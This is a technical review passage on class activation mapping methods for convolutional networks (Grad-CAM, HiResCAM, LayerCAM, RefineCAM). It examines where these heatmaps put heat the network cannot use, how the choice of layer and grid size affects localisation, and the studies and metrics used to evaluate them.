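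Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, studied the error in networks where part of the image has no effect on the output. They began with a theorem about a small network that has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, max-pooling and one linear layer. The weights that connect the lower half of the pooled grid to the output are zero. All the other weights are random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, as in a network before training. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at position $(i,j)$ satisfies

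$$\mathbb{E}[L(i,j)]\ \ge\ \frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\|m\|$$

where $h\times w$ is the size of the grid before pooling, $h'\times w'$ its size afterwards, and $\|m\|$ the overall brightness of the patch of image under the filter (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values). Unless the patch is completely black, the bound is above zero, even in the half of the image that can't affect the score.

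The ReLU accounts for much of this result. The random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the expected value before the ReLU is zero everywhere. The ReLU removes the negative values, which makes the average positive. The bound is also the same for the half of the image that the network does use. The theorem therefore shows that Grad-CAM on an untrained network responds to image content wherever it is, but it doesn't cover trained networks.

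Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge this limit and the restriction to a single linear layer, though they note that networks have usually ended in one linear layer since ResNet. But the theorem doesn't cover ResNet itself, because ResNet averages each feature map before that layer, so its classifier can't ignore the lower half of the grid while using the upper half.

To find out whether the error persists after training, they built a variant of VGG-16 without the final pooling layer. They connected the first fully connected layer directly to the 14×14 grid and fixed its weights for the lowest nine rows at zero. After training on ImageNet, the network got 66.5% of validation images right with its first guess and 87.0% with its first five. The same network without the zeroed weights got 71.5% and 90.4%. The drop is small, probably because the main object in an ImageNet photograph is usually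 near the centre.

The classifier uses only the top five rows of cells, but these cells have large receptive fields. By the formula for conv5_3, the fifth row can depend on pixels as far down as row 169, counting from 0. The lowest 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, therefore have no effect on the score.

The researchers then made 100 test images, which they call STACK-MIX. Each one joins the top 170 rows of a photograph of an animal to the bottom 54 rows of another photograph of the same kind of animal. For a second set, STACK-GEN, they used an image generator to produce 100 pictures of one animal on top of another and cropped them so that the lower animal was mostly in the unseen area. They measured the heat in that area by

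$$\mu=\frac{\|\text{heatmap in the lowest 54 rows}\|}{\|\text{whole heatmap}\|}$$

where the bars again mean the square root of the sum of squares. The table gives the average for several methods, in per cent:

| Method | How it weights the feature maps | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | average of positive gradients, adjusted by higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
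| XGrad-CAM | average gradient, counting cells with high values more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | class score when the feature map masks the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | fall in the score when the feature map is set to zero | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| HiResCAM | separate gradient for every cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All the methods that use one weight per feature map put heat on parts of the image that can't affect the network's output. These include Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which don't use gradients, so noisy gradients are not the cause. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so they respond to the lower animal as they do to the upper one. A feature map's weight applies to the whole map, so a high weight due to the upper animal also puts heat on the lower one.

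A heatmap with the same value everywhere would score 49% on this measure, so Grad-CAM does put less heat in the unseen area than an uninformative map would. However, the measure counts only heat in the lowest 54 pixel rows. The cells the classifier ignores cover nine of the grid's fourteen rows, and heat on the rest of those cells isn't counted. The images are also close to a worst case, since each has a second animal of the same kind in the unseen area. The experiment doesn't show how large the error is in an ordinary VGG-16, which has no masked rows.

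HiResCAM gives the masked cells a value of zero because they have no connection to the output, so their gradient is zero however many fully connected layers come later. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that HiResCAM also leaves out parts of the image that affect the score. Its enlarged heatmap is blank from pixel row 88 down, which is 61% of the image, while only 24% of the image has no effect on the score.

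The difference comes from the receptive fields. Software draws the fifth row of cells over pixel rows 64 to 79, and interpolation makes the heat fade to zero by the centre of the sixth row, at about pixel row 88. But cells in the fifth row can depend on pixels down to row 169. The 82 pixel rows from there back to row 88, 37% of the image, are blank on the heatmap but can affect the score through cells drawn higher up. If the influence of pixels on a cell follows the bell curve estimated for conv5_3, with a standard deviation of about 26 pixels, roughly a quarter of the influence on the fifth row comes from this blank area. HiResCAM correctly shows which cells the classifier used, but a blank patch on the enlarged heatmap doesn't mean the pixels there had no influence.

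### The original localisation scores

Early comparisons of CAM and Grad-CAM mostly evaluated bounding boxes. The table shows the percentage errors that Selvaraju and colleagues reported on ImageNet's validation images. A localisation counts as correct only if the class is right and the box fits the object.

| Method | Localisation, top one | Localisation, top five | Classification, top one | Classification, top five |
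|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on VGG-16 | 56.5 | 46.4 | 30.4 | 10.9 |
| CAM on a modified VGG-16 | 57.2 | 45.1 | 33.4 | 12.2 |
| Pixel gradients on VGG-16 | 61.1 | 51.5 | 30.4 | 10.9 |
| c-MWP on VGG-16 | 70.9 | 63.0 | 30.4 | 10.9 |

c-MWP is an earlier method that passes a class score back through the network as a set of probabilities. Grad-CAM's small lead over CAM in the top-one column comes from its better classifier. Grad-CAM placed a correct box on 43.5% of all images, which is 62.5% of the images that VGG-16 classified correctly. For CAM the figures are 42.8% and 64.3%, so CAM's boxes were slightly more accurate when the class was right. This is consistent with CAM's map being an exact split of the score, which Grad-CAM's map on VGG-16 is not. But the networks also differ in their last layers and training, and either difference could explain a gap this small.

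Selvaraju and colleagues also ran a version of the pointing game in which a method could score a hit by returning a weak map for a class that wasn't in the photograph. Using GoogLeNet, Grad-CAM scored 70.6% and c-MWP 60.3%. GoogLeNet normally ends in global average pooling, so if they used its last convolutional grid, CAM would have produced the same maps, and the result is no evidence that averaging gradients works better than using position-specific weights.

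### Whether to keep the averaging

Cai defends averaging, arguing that gradients in deep networks can be noisy or close to zero, whereas feature maps are more dependable because they keep the layout of the image. Using one average gradient per map preserves more of that layout but may divide the score less accurately.

Birchfield argues similarly from his network that recognised cars by a white square. On images without the square, a map of pixel gradients peaked in the empty corner only 56% of the time, much less often than Grad-CAM, and he attributes the difference to Grad-CAM's averaging. The comparison can't establish this, because the two methods also use different layers. Running HiResCAM on the same layer as Grad-CAM would have isolated the effect of averaging.

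*A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026), a more recent comparison, does use both methods on one layer. It turns computer programs into images, classifies them with MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, and finds that the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps are very similar. The paper attributes this to the small size of the last grid, 7×7, but the 2×2 example shows that the methods can disagree even on a small grid. MobileNetV2 normally has global average pooling after its last grid. If the researchers kept it and added only one linear layer, the maps had to be identical up to a constant.

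Other researchers have used HiResCAM where its guarantee doesn't apply. *On Thin Ice* (2025) uses it and a related method, LayerCAM, to explain how a detector finds animals in aerial photographs. The animals are often small or partly hidden, and the paper uses these two methods because they don't average over positions. However, it takes the maps from the last block of a ResNet inside Faster R-CNN, which has several more stages after that block. HiResCAM keeps the position of each gradient there, which may well help with small animals, but its values don't necessarily add up to the detector's score.

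A different solution is to design the network so that its last feature maps are already heatmaps. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) assigns $R$ of the feature maps in the penultimate layer to each class and proves that their average is the Grad-CAM map:

$$L_c(i,j)=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{k\in c}A_k(i,j)$$

One forward pass then gives heatmaps for all classes, while Grad-CAM needs a separate gradient calculation for each. Like CAM, this method requires a particular architecture, so it can't explain an already trained classifier. *Soft-CAM* (2025), which also builds the explanation into the network, gives a reason to accept that restriction in medical imaging: heatmaps computed after training may not reflect how the network reached its answer.

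For existing networks, Grad-CAM's main advantage is speed. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, still recommends methods of its type as the fastest first check. It finds that gradient-free methods are often more faithful or better at localisation but can take more computation. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM need a forward pass for every channel, or 512 passes for conv5_3. HiResCAM needs the same single backward pass as Grad-CAM, so speed is not a reason to average the gradients.

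## What happens when the heatmap is taken from an earlier layer

Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, because the gradients of the class score exist at every depth. Step 4 of the argument can therefore be tested by computing heatmaps at several layers of one network and seeing which is best. The published comparisons don't all favour the last layer. How good a heatmap is depends on the layer, the heatmap method, and the size of the object relative to the stride.

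### The pictures behind the original claim

Selvaraju and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps for the class "tiger cat" at successive convolutional layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. They report that the best-looking maps often came from the deepest layer and localisation got progressively worse towards the input. They attribute this to shallower layers having smaller receptive fields and responding only to local features that matter to the next layers.

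This evidence consists of pictures for a single class. The reported ImageNet localisation errors come from the last layer, so there is no figure for how much worse an earlier layer would have been. Zhou and colleagues' shortened GoogLeNet produced better bounding boxes than the full network, which suggests that less depth can help on photographs too, although that result compares two networks rather than two layers of the same one.

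Selvaraju and colleagues also looked at a 200-layer ResNet. Heatmaps from its last convolutional layer and from the other residual blocks in the last group located both a cat and a dog correctly. In earlier groups, which have finer grids, the maps failed to locate the animal. Maps from neighbouring layers were mostly similar, with larger changes where the grid changes size. ResNets with 18 and 50 layers showed the same trend.

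If the loss of high-level content were the only cause, the maps should deteriorate gradually, since Alain and Bengio's probes got worse block by block. The structure of a residual block suggests a further cause. Each block adds a correction $F(x)$ to its input $x$. The class score is linear in the output of the last block, so if we ignore the ReLU, the derivative with respect to that block's input is

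$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_k(i,j)}=\frac{w_{c,k}}{Z}+(\text{the effect through }F)$$

The first term is the same at every position, so Grad-CAM's averaging leaves it unchanged. Earlier blocks in the group keep this constant term and add more corrections to it. The group's first block changes the number of channels and the size of the grid, so it has to pass its input through a trained filter before adding it. Channels in the previous group therefore have a less direct link to the class score. This could explain the abrupt change between groups, but the pictures alone can't confirm it.

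### When averaging cancels the evidence

Further back in the network, averaging the gradients can remove a channel from the heatmap altogether. Suppose that a channel responds equally to fur at two positions, one on a cat and one on a dog. Later layers combine the fur with the shapes around it, so a stronger response raises the "tiger cat" score at the first position and lowers it at the second:

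$$A=(4,\;4),\qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A}=(1,\;-1)$$

The average derivative is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the channel no weight. HiResCAM multiplies each value by its own derivative, which gives $(4,-4)$ and marks the cat. The derivatives can't cancel this way at the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, where the derivative is the same at every position, but they can at earlier layers, even in networks for which Grad-CAM is exact at the last one.

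The two methods can be compared at several depths in a study of brain scans. In *Benchmarking Class Activation Map Methods for Explainable Brain Hemorrhage Classification*, Rafati, Hoseyni and colleagues (2025) trained EfficientNetV2-S, a convolutional network, to tell whether a slice of a head CT scan shows bleeding. Their data came from 327 scans with 12,067 slices, on which annotators had marked the bleeding pixel by pixel, and they kept 66 patients for testing. The input was 512×512 pixels.

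They applied nine heatmap methods to the last three stages of the network. In the standard design, stage 5 has a stride of 16 pixels and stages 6 and 7 have a stride of 32, so the grids are 32×32, 16×16 and 16×16. They turned each heatmap into a region by applying a threshold, then compared the region $M$ with the annotated bleeding $G$ using the Dice score:

$$\mathrm{Dice}=\frac{2\,|M\cap G|}{|M|+|G|}$$

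A score of 1 means a perfect match. The table gives the scores of seven of the methods, with the pixels of all slices pooled:

| Method | Stage 5 (32×32) | Stage 6 (16×16) | Stage 7 (16×16, last) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.174 | 0.312 | 0.364 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.079 | 0.307 | 0.365 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.222 | 0.220 | 0.077 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.574 | 0.107 | 0.323 |
| HiResCAM | 0.522 | 0.442 | 0.422 |
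| LayerCAM | 0.491 | 0.440 | 0.431 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.231 | 0.475 | 0.224 |

Rafati and colleagues conclude that intermediate layers are the most informative for localisation. Their conclusion fits the results for HiResCAM and for LayerCAM, a similar method that ignores negative gradients. But plain Grad-CAM did best at the last stage and worst at stage 5, as Selvaraju and colleagues would have predicted.

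At stage 5, Grad-CAM's region missed the bleeding entirely in 54% of slices, while HiResCAM's region, computed from the same feature maps and gradients, missed it in 2%. Stage 5 evidently contained the location of the bleeding, and Grad-CAM lost it by averaging the gradients. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute the poor maps from earlier layers to small receptive fields and less semantic features, but in this network much of the decline comes from how Grad-CAM weights the feature maps.

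Stages 6 and 7 have the same grid, so comparing them shows the effect of depth without a change in resolution. Grad-CAM did better with the extra depth, while HiResCAM did slightly worse. HiResCAM's larger improvement came at stage 5, where the grid is finer.

Ablation-CAM doesn't fit this explanation neatly. It also uses a single weight per feature map, yet it had the highest score in the study at stage 5. It sets a channel to zero and measures how far the class score falls, so it counts the channel's effect only where the channel is active. The average gradient also includes positions where the channel is inactive, which could be most of the 1,024 for a channel that responds to blood. This difference may not explain Ablation-CAM's high score, because XGrad-CAM also gives more weight to active positions and scored only 0.222. The drop in Ablation-CAM's score at stage 6 is also unexplained.

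Small differences in the table may also be unreliable. EfficientNetV2-S normally ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, in which case Grad-CAM and HiResCAM must give the same map at stage 7, but their scores were 0.364 and 0.422. When Rafati and colleagues averaged the Dice scores of individual slices instead, the two methods got 0.382 and 0.384. They had tuned the threshold separately for each method and stage, which may explain the difference. At stage 5 the gap is large by either calculation (0.157 against 0.470 for individual slices), and thresholds are unlikely to explain it.

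### A heatmap with four cells

*MalariAI* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) has an even coarser grid. The system finds blood cells in microscope images and classifies them by the stage of the malaria parasite inside. Its classifier, a small convolutional network called EfficientNet-B0, receives each cell as a 64×64-pixel crop. The last layer has a stride of 32, so its grid is 2×2.

Apurba and colleagues measured the share of Grad-CAM++ heat that fell inside the annotated box around the blood cell. The box fills about 83% of the crop, so a uniform heatmap would score 0.8340 on average. Heatmaps from the last layer scored 0.8343 on average.

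They then tried four earlier layers without retraining the network. PyTorch numbers the stages of EfficientNet-B0 from `features[0]` to `features[8]`. The grid sizes for `features[2]` and `features[3]` below follow from the standard strides:

| Target layer | Grid for a 64×64 crop | Heat in the box compared with chance |
|---|---|---|
| `features[2]` | 16×16 | no clear gain |
| `features[3]` | 8×8 | no clear gain |
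| `features[4]` | 4×4 | no clear gain |
| `features[5]` | 4×4 | 0.8831 against 0.8346 |
| `features[8]` (last) | 2×2 | 0.8343 against 0.8340 |

The result for `features[5]` comes from 326 correctly classified parasite crops. The gain held for all four parasite stages, ranging from 0.033 for the ring stage to 0.079 for schizonts. Resolution can't be the only factor, because `features[4]` has the same grid as `features[5]` and the two layers before it have finer ones. Apurba and colleagues conclude that depth and resolution both matter. However, Grad-CAM++ also uses one weight per feature map, and it scored only 0.079 at stage 5 in the haemorrhage study, so the earlier layers might have done better with HiResCAM.

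The result at the last layer was inevitable, whatever the network had learned. The crop is centred on the box, so the box covers the same share of each of the four cells. If the cells have values $H_1$ to $H_4$, the box has area $|B|$ and the crop has area $N$, then

$$\frac{\text{heat in the box}}{\text{all heat}}=\frac{\tfrac{|B|}{4}\,(H_1+H_2+H_3+H_4)}{\tfrac{N}{4}\,(H_1+H_2+H_3+H_4)}=\frac{|B|}{N}$$

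which is exactly the score of a uniform heatmap. Bilinear interpolation doesn't change this, because the contributions of the four cells are mirror images of one another. The tiny difference of 0.0003 is probably due to rounding. The test therefore reveals nothing about how well the last layer represents parasites, only that four cells can't separate the middle of a crop from its margin.

A 4×4 grid can score above chance only by having more heat in the middle of the crop. A heatmap that was brightest in the middle for every image would also score above chance. Swapping the heatmaps between crops and rescoring them would have shown how much of the gain over chance depended on the image.

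The gain is also modest, since the share of heat outside the box fell from 16.5% to 11.7%. Because the box surrounds the whole blood cell, the score doesn't measure whether the heatmap marks the parasite or another part of the cell. It therefore gives little support to the claim that microscopists can use the maps to check individual parasites.

### How many cells an object needs

In both medical studies, at least some methods worked best at the last layer with a stride of 16, just before the grid shrank for the final time. One would expect this if the object is too small for the last grid but the evidence for the class still improves with depth.

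The number of cells across an object is its width $w$, in pixels of the network's input, divided by the stride $s$. A simple case shows how much this limits localisation. Suppose that a square object is $n$ cells wide and lies half a cell off the grid in both directions, and that the heatmap marks the best possible set of whole cells. If $n$ is 1, the object touches four cells, and the best intersection over union is 0.25. From $n=2$ upwards, it is better to leave out the four corner cells, which gives

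$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{n^2-1}{(n+1)^2-3}$$

| Cells across the object | Best IoU with whole cells |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.81 |

A bird 30 pixels wide covers about one cell in the last layer of ResNet-50. Even a perfect choice of cells could give an overlap score of only about 0.25, below the 0.5 that ImageNet's localisation test requires. Interpolation can improve this score if partly covered cells have lower values, but an actual heatmap also has other errors.

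Thin objects are harder still. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for outlining objects in photographs, the maps missed some very thin bicycles, possibly because the grid was only 14×14. In another photograph, the maps highlighted two people's faces but not their clothes. The researchers suggest this is because faces are the most useful part for recognising people. If so, a finer grid would not have helped.

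Heatmaps from the last convolutional layer can sometimes locate small objects, since locating an object takes fewer cells than tracing its outline. Selvaraju and colleagues also computed Grad-CAM maps for an image-captioning model from conv5_3, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. One map located every kite and person in a photograph, although they were fairly small.

A reasonable rule of thumb is to have at least three cells across the object, and so to use the deepest layer with

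$$s\le \frac{w}{3}$$

The rule selects the last layer of ResNet-50 for an object at least 96 pixels wide, and the last layer with a stride of 16 for one between 48 and 95 pixels wide. It is an untested inference from the geometry and the two medical studies. The blood cells are roughly 58 pixels wide in their 64-pixel crops, so the rule would select `features[5]`. This agrees with the blood cell study, but it is not independent support because that study helped to suggest the rule.

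The rule also suits only methods that keep the position of each gradient, such as HiResCAM. Plain Grad-CAM did worse at the finer stage 5 in the haemorrhage study, and it failed in the earlier groups of the 200-layer ResNet. HiResCAM is guaranteed to split the class score exactly only at the last layer, so a finer map from an earlier layer lacks that guarantee.

Very small objects require going back to layers that separate the classes poorly. Alain and Bengio's probes of ResNet-50 made far more errors at the end of the second stage, where the stride is 8, than at the end of the last. Enlarging the image avoids this problem. If its width and height grow by a factor $r$, an object that was $w$ pixels wide covers $rw/s$ cells across in the same layer, where $s$ is the layer's stride.

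In the haemorrhage study, larger inputs also improved classification. Rafati and colleagues trained networks on images 224, 448 and 512 pixels wide, and the F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, were 0.892, 0.906 and 0.909. With a stride of 32, the last grids for these inputs are 7×7, 14×14 and 16×16. They didn't compare heatmaps across the input sizes. A network trained on small images may do worse when objects appear larger, and computation also grows with $r^2$.

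### Tests in which the relevant region is known

The region a doctor annotates isn't necessarily the region the network used. A network might recognise bleeding partly from how it displaces the surrounding tissue. A heatmap that correctly included this tissue would get a lower Dice score than one that left it out.

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, reduced this problem by designing tasks in which the useful information comes from a known part of the brain. Using about 45,000 magnetic resonance scans, they trained three-dimensional versions of ResNet-50 to predict measurements such as the volume of the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain. Before training, they processed each measurement to make it specific to its structure. When they removed the measured structure from the scans, prediction accuracy fell almost to zero. A heatmap that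 misses the structure is therefore probably unfaithful as well as badly localised.

Grad-CAM's maps were often diffuse and in the wrong place, even when the task depended on a single structure. SmoothGrad, which averages the input gradients over several noisy copies of the image, located the structures much more reliably. On ImageNet photographs, however, Grad-CAM scored highly and SmoothGrad scored lower.

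Siegel and colleagues blame a mismatch between the two kinds of image, because brain scans have no separate objects with sharp edges and neighbouring regions are strongly correlated. The stride may also contribute. If the three-dimensional network kept ResNet-50's stride of 32, a cell would be about 3 centimetres wide in a scan at 1-millimetre resolution, much wider than a fold of the insula, one of the structures they tested. SmoothGrad doesn't depend on the grid of any convolutional layer.

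The task could also put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage. The network predicts a quantity, so regions that lower the prediction are as relevant as regions that raise it, but Grad-CAM's usual ReLU would remove the regions that lower it from the heatmap.

The good result on ImageNet is some evidence that Grad-CAM works on ordinary photographs, where the main object is often large, but it doesn't show that the last layer is better than the others.

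### The risk of choosing a layer by overlap

Choosing the layer whose heatmap best matches the annotated objects can be misleading, because a heatmap may match them well without containing any information about why the network gave its answer. Eigen-CAM, for example, finds the strongest common pattern in the feature maps and ignores which class the user asks about. Yet in the haemorrhage study, its stage 6 heatmaps matched the bleeding with a Dice score of 0.475, higher than that of any of the nine methods at the last stage.

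Selvaraju and colleagues found a smaller example when they modified Grad-CAM so that only positive gradients at active units passed back through the ReLUs. The localisation error fell slightly, to 59.1%, but the maps distinguished between classes less well. Anyone comparing the two versions by their bounding boxes alone would have chosen the modified one.

A heatmap can locate an object well even when the network misclassifies the image. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 assigned a probability above 0.9999 to "airliner" and about $10^{-16}$ to "tiger cat". Grad-CAM's map for "tiger cat" still marked the cat. They present this as a sign of robustness, which it is for localisation, but the map doesn't explain why the network predicted "airliner".

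The greatest danger of choosing the layer whose heatmap best overlaps the object is that it can hide a network's reliance on the background. In Birchfield's experiment with the white square, the correct heatmap had almost no overlap with the car, so anyone choosing a layer this way would have discarded it for one that happened to cover the car. The heatmaps for the classifier of doctors and nurses marked faces before the researchers retrained it, and white coats and stethoscopes afterwards. If the researchers had first picked a layer by how well its heatmaps covered the medical clothing, they also might never have noticed the original problem.

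A safer way to choose a layer is to compare each layer's heatmaps with the effect of covering parts of the image, as Selvaraju and colleagues did for the last layer. This comparison needs no annotated objects, so it doesn't favour maps that match them. But the size of the covering patch limits the detail it can test. Selvaraju and colleagues tried patches from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found 35 pixels a good compromise between sharp and smooth results. A patch of that size is wider than a cell in the last layer of ResNet-50, so the comparison can show which layer's heatmaps mark the right area but can't confirm the finer detail that an earlier layer adds.

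## Methods that combine deep and shallow layers

Several methods combine the class information from a deep layer with the finer detail of a shallow layer or of the input pixels. The combined heatmaps look sharper, and many fit the outlines of objects better. The added detail could be evidence about the network's decision, or it could just sharpen the edges of a region that the deep layer had already marked.

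### Guided Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues proposed the first such combination together with Grad-CAM itself. They enlarge the Grad-CAM map from the last convolutional layer to the size of the photograph. They then multiply it, pixel by pixel, by a picture from guided backpropagation, a method that carries the gradient of the class score back to the pixels but lets only positive gradients through at active ReLUs. If $L_c(x)$ is the enlarged Grad-CAM map at pixel $x$ and $B_c(x)$ the guided backpropagation picture, the result is

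$$G_c(x)=L_c(x)\,B_c(x)$$

For the class "tiger cat" and a photograph of a cat and a dog, Guided Grad-CAM shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes and leaves out the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues note that stripes are important for recognising this kind of cat. But the picture is weak evidence that the network used them, because guided backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for every class. If $B_c$ and $B_d$ are equal for two classes $c$ and $d$, then wherever $G_d(x)$ isn't zero,

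$$\frac{G_c(x)}{G_d(x)}=\frac{L_c(x)}{L_d(x)}$$

and the whole difference between the classes comes from the coarse map. The stripes would appear even if the network had recognised the cat by its ears, as long as they lay inside the region that Grad-CAM marked.

Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 paid workers pictures computed for one of the two kinds of object in a photograph and asked which kind each picture was for. The workers were right 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation and 61.23% with Guided Grad-CAM, while guessing would give about 50%. Adding the coarse map clearly helped, but the workers never saw a plain Grad-CAM map, so the test can't show whether the fine detail also helped.

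In a second test, 54 workers compared pictures from VGG-16 and AlexNet for photographs that both networks had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated VGG-16, the more accurate network, as more reliable by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and by 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone. People could pick out the better network even from guided backpropagation pictures, which barely depend on the class, so such ratings are weak evidence of whether a picture explains a particular answer.

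In the more direct comparison with occlusion, the rank correlation was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for the product of the two, so nearly all the agreement comes from the coarse Grad-CAM map. The covering patches were much wider than a stripe, so the test can't rule out that some of the fine lines matter.

### LayerCAM and a weight for every position

In *LayerCAM* (2021), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues reconsider how feature maps relate to their gradients and compute class heatmaps in the shallow layers, because the last layer's small grid gives only a rough location.

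Because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, it can highlight positions that don't affect the score, as the 2×2 example showed. The problem is worse in shallow layers, where channels respond to simple patterns that occur all over a photograph. If an edge channel responds equally to a bird and to the branches behind it, Grad-CAM makes the branches as bright as the bird, even if only the edges on the bird affect the "bird" score.

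LayerCAM gives each position its own weight, which is the derivative there if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$L_c(i,j)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}\Big)\,A_k(i,j)\Big)$$

The branches then get no heat from the edge channel.

Unlike HiResCAM, LayerCAM discards negative derivatives before adding up the channels, so it doesn't split the class score exactly, even at the last layer of ResNet-50. For example, if one channel adds 3 to the score at some cell and another subtracts 3, HiResCAM correctly gives the cell zero, but LayerCAM gives it 3.

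To combine several stages, LayerCAM takes the largest value at each pixel, according to Faget, Lisani and Colom (2026), in *Combi-CAM*. With $L_{c,l}$ as the enlarged map from stage $l$, the fused map is

$$F_c(x)=\max_l L_{c,l}(x)$$

A bright point in a shallow map stays bright in the combined map even if the deep map is dark there. Shallow layers can therefore add regions that the last layer missed, but they can also add noise.

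The fused maps produce better bounding boxes than Grad-CAM. *Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) quotes these percentages from the LayerCAM paper for ImageNet's validation images.

| Method | Localisation accuracy, top one | Localisation accuracy, top five |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 43.6 | 54.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 45.4 | 56.4 |
| LayerCAM | 47.2 | 58.7 |

When each map came from a single stage, the haemorrhage study by Rafati and colleagues found that LayerCAM did better at stage 5 than at the last stage, while Grad-CAM did much worse there. On photographs, *Bagging Regional Classification Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) found that Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ gave noisier maps at the first two stages of a ResNet. Even PCS, a method intended for intermediate layers, had a pixel-level precision score 30.97% lower at the first stage (a 56×56 grid) than at the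 last (28×28), so a finer grid alone is evidently not enough to make a map precise.

LayerCAM's lead also depends on the threshold that turns a heatmap into an outline. On the PASCAL VOC training images, Cai and Abhayaratne measured a mean intersection over union of 54.02% for LayerCAM and 44.83% for Grad-CAM, each at its best threshold. Averaged over all thresholds, LayerCAM scored 26.59%, Grad-CAM 25.64%, and the original CAM 26.78%. They explain that the fused map has a few very bright points and is weak elsewhere, so a high threshold removes most of the object.

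### Where the class information in a shallow map comes from

*Relevance-CAM* (2021) addresses the noise in shallow gradients differently. It takes its weights from relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the layers by fixed rules. The paper reports that in some networks even shallow layers can extract class-specific features, despite their small receptive fields.

A class-specific heatmap at a shallow layer does not prove that the layer itself can distinguish classes. The layer's feature maps are the same for every class, and only their weights depend on the class. Those weights come from gradients or relevance scores that pass back through all the later layers. For example, the derivative for "bird" can be high at one edge and zero at another because a deep layer recognised the bird. A linear probe is a better test of what the shallow layer can distinguish, and Alain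 and Bengio's probes did poorly at the end of the first stage of ResNet-50.

A heatmap from a shallow layer can still be evidence about the decision. The derivative at each position measures how a small change in the local detail there would affect the class score, so the map can show which details the later layers responded to. LayerCAM's shallow maps are therefore better evidence about the decision than the fine lines in Guided Grad-CAM, which hardly change with the class. But the derivatives describe only small changes, and removing a detail altogether could have a different effect.

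### Multiplying the maps of several layers

Domeniconi and colleagues combine layers by multiplication. Their method, RefineCAM, starts from a chosen shallow layer $l$ and uses an existing method, such as Grad-CAM++ or LayerCAM, to compute a map there and at each deeper layer on a list. It enlarges all the maps to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, multiplies them pixel by pixel, and rescales the result to values between 0 and 1. Before the rescaling, the map is

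$$R_c(x)=\prod_{m\ge l}L_{c,m}(x)$$

Domeniconi and colleagues compare this to a logical AND, because a pixel stays bright only if it is highlighted in every layer. *Shallow Feature Matters for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2021) had earlier multiplied shallow and deep feature maps to filter out the background and sharpen boundaries.

A zero in any of the maps makes the product zero, so the shallow layers can trim the region the deepest layer marked but can't extend it. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that RefineCAM can't recover regions the original maps omit. This is a problem if the deep map is misplaced. Zhang and Günther found that cells in the last grid of deep networks can depend on pixels some distance away. If the evidence from a dog's ear ends up two cells to the side, the shallow map marks the ear, the deep map marks the wall beside it,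 and the product can erase both.

Multiplication also makes a map look more focused even when the layers add nothing new. If four layers give identical maps, their product is the fourth power of one map, which turns 0.8 into 0.41 and 0.5 into 0.06.

### How RefineCAM scores

Domeniconi and colleagues evaluate their maps with a new measure, ARCC, which combines three scores. One of them is ROAD ("remove and debias"), an existing test of faithfulness. It removes a share $q$ of the pixels and fills the gaps with values blended from their surroundings. Let $P_{\text{least}}(q)$ be the probability of the class after removing the least important pixels and $P_{\text{most}}(q)$ the probability after removing the most important ones. Then

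$$\mathrm{ROAD}=\frac14\sum_{q\in\{0.2,\,0.4,\,0.6,\,0.8\}}\big(P_{\text{least}}(q)-P_{\text{most}}(q)\big)$$

Another score, coherency $h$, is the correlation between the heatmap and a new heatmap computed after darkening the photograph wherever the first one is low. Complexity $m$ measures how much of the heatmap is active, so a small bright region scores low. ARCC is the harmonic mean

$$\mathrm{ARCC}=\frac{3}{\dfrac1h+\dfrac1{1-m}+\dfrac1{\mathrm{ROAD}}}$$

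which is low if any of its parts is low.

To check the measure, Domeniconi and colleagues placed coloured circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The backgrounds had the same distribution for every class, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy, so they presumably used the shapes. Among the measures compared, ARCC agreed best with how well a heatmap matched the shape. On FunnyBirds, another artificial dataset, ROAD alone did about as well.

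The table gives the average ARCC on 1,000 ImageNet photographs for three convolutional networks, before and after refinement:

| Method | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.47 → 0.65 |
| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.58 → 0.64 |
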